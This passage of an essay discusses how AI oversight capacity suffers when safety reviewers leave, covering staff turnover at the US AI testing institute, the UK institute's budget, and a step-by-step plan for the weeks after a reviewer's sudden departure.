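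AI companies also recruit from the organisations that check them. Balesni, a founding member of Apollo, moved to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A purchase would have removed an entire outside evaluator, even if every researcher had kept doing the same work. OpenAI's terms for its evaluators include conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods, which may slow such moves.

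### Turnover in government institutes

A public institute might seem a safer place to keep oversight capacity, because no AI company can fire its staff or buy it. The US Commerce Department has one that tests advanced models. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

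The institute has had trouble keeping a director. Collin Burns lasted less than a week in April 2026 (24matins, *Le patron des standards IA aux États-Unis s'en va*, 2026). The government fired him, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Chris Fall took over that month and resigned in July, leaving no permanent successor (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, 2026). Arvind Raman, who directs the larger agency that houses the institute, became acting head as well.

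Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that an official said Fall's appointment had been interim from the start and that the department expected to name a director within weeks. If so, his exit was less surprising than it looked, but the succession plan still failed. The centre had no permanent director in November, and the government doesn't appear to have appointed one by early December.

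The centre's place in the government has changed too. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in October that three senior officials would move from the centre and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials said the centre's officials had been asked to report to the White House informally. Supporters hope this will bring the centre more attention and money, while critics fear politics will influence its findings.

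The three officials might well gain influence by working closer to the president. The centre's other testers may lose their most useful colleagues, depending on how much of the work moves with the three, whose names aren't public. With an acting head at one agency and senior officials reporting elsewhere, it may also be unclear who is responsible for judging a dangerous model.

The centre has also stopped publishing its assessments of AI systems, and in August Congress started asking why. A published report remains available after its author resigns, and the public and researchers at other organisations can learn from it. If the results stay inside a small office, the next director depends more on whoever remembers the work.

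The UK AI Security Institute does similar work on about eight times the American centre's budget of $10 million a year. If an experienced tester costs $250,000 a year with overheads, $10 million would pay for at most 40 testers, with nothing left for computing, while $80 million would pay for 320. The British institute can more easily afford a second and third person for each function. It was still publishing in late 2026, including a report on one of its own tests that had gone wrong.

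The institute can still lose staff to better offers. Jasmine Wang led a team there before she returned to OpenAI in 2025. It is also part of a government department, so ministers could reorganise it. Its money mostly buys depth of staff, which helps when one person resigns but is much less help against a decision to change the whole institute.

Neither institute can fully replace a company's own reviewers. In the United States, companies submit new models for testing voluntarily, so the centre can't insist on seeing an unreleased model when A resigns. If it had stable leadership and published regularly, it could preserve methods and retain experienced people that any company could learn from or hire.

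### The first weeks after a sudden loss

Suppose A resigns on a Monday and is gone by Friday, or doesn't come back from a meeting with the head of safety. A reasonable order of work would be:

1. On the first day, a senior manager gives E all of A's powers in writing, and pauses any launch that was waiting for A's verdict.
2. The same day, the company saves A's logs, notes and messages, redirects A's mail to E, and ends A's access. Someone should check that the access has really ended, since by Wang's account OpenAI's IT department failed to remove hers when she asked.
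3. Within two days, E calls everyone outside the company who dealt with A, and asks what A had promised them and what they are waiting for.
4. By the end of the first week, the team has crossed A off its map, found the functions that nobody covers, and gone through A's unfinished reviews.
5. In the second week, E reviews a set of reports with planted flaws, and an outside evaluator starts giving a second reading of the most important real results.
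6. By the end of the month, the company has decided how to fill the post, and a director or someone else outside the reporting line has asked the remaining staff privately whether they are thinking of leaving.

The calls in step 3 are easy to forget because outside contacts aren't on the company's organisation chart. If nobody makes them, an evaluator who has found a problem may write to an address that nobody reads. The contacts' notes may also be the only record of what A agreed with them, especially in talks like Balesni's.

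Pausing everything would do more harm than good. In six weeks the team sees about six reassuring results, and on the earlier numbers E would miss about 0.23 more misleading ones than A would have, which is less than a one in four chance of an extra mistake. Most results can therefore go ahead on E's verdict, while any result that could lead to the release of a more dangerous model waits for a second reader. The manager should write down on the first day what would end the pause, such as E finding a set number of planted flaws. Otherwise the team will probably end the pause to meet the launch date.

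Colleagues also need to know what they may still do. If A left after a dispute about talking to outsiders, E may stop calling METR as a precaution, and the company would lose a relationship it never meant to give up. A manager usually can't explain a dismissal in detail, but can tell staff the same day which evaluators they may talk to, about what, and whom to ask if they're unsure.

If A resigns on good terms, E can also ask A for help. A few hours going through the unfinished reviews with A, while A still remembers them, would probably help E more than the same time spent searching old messages. After a dismissal, A may refuse, and the company's lawyers may lock A's files as evidence, so E should ask for a working copy straight away. But the company chooses the date of a dismissal, and if it has investigated A for weeks beforehand, it has had time to decide who will take over A's reviews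 and who will phone A's contacts that afternoon.
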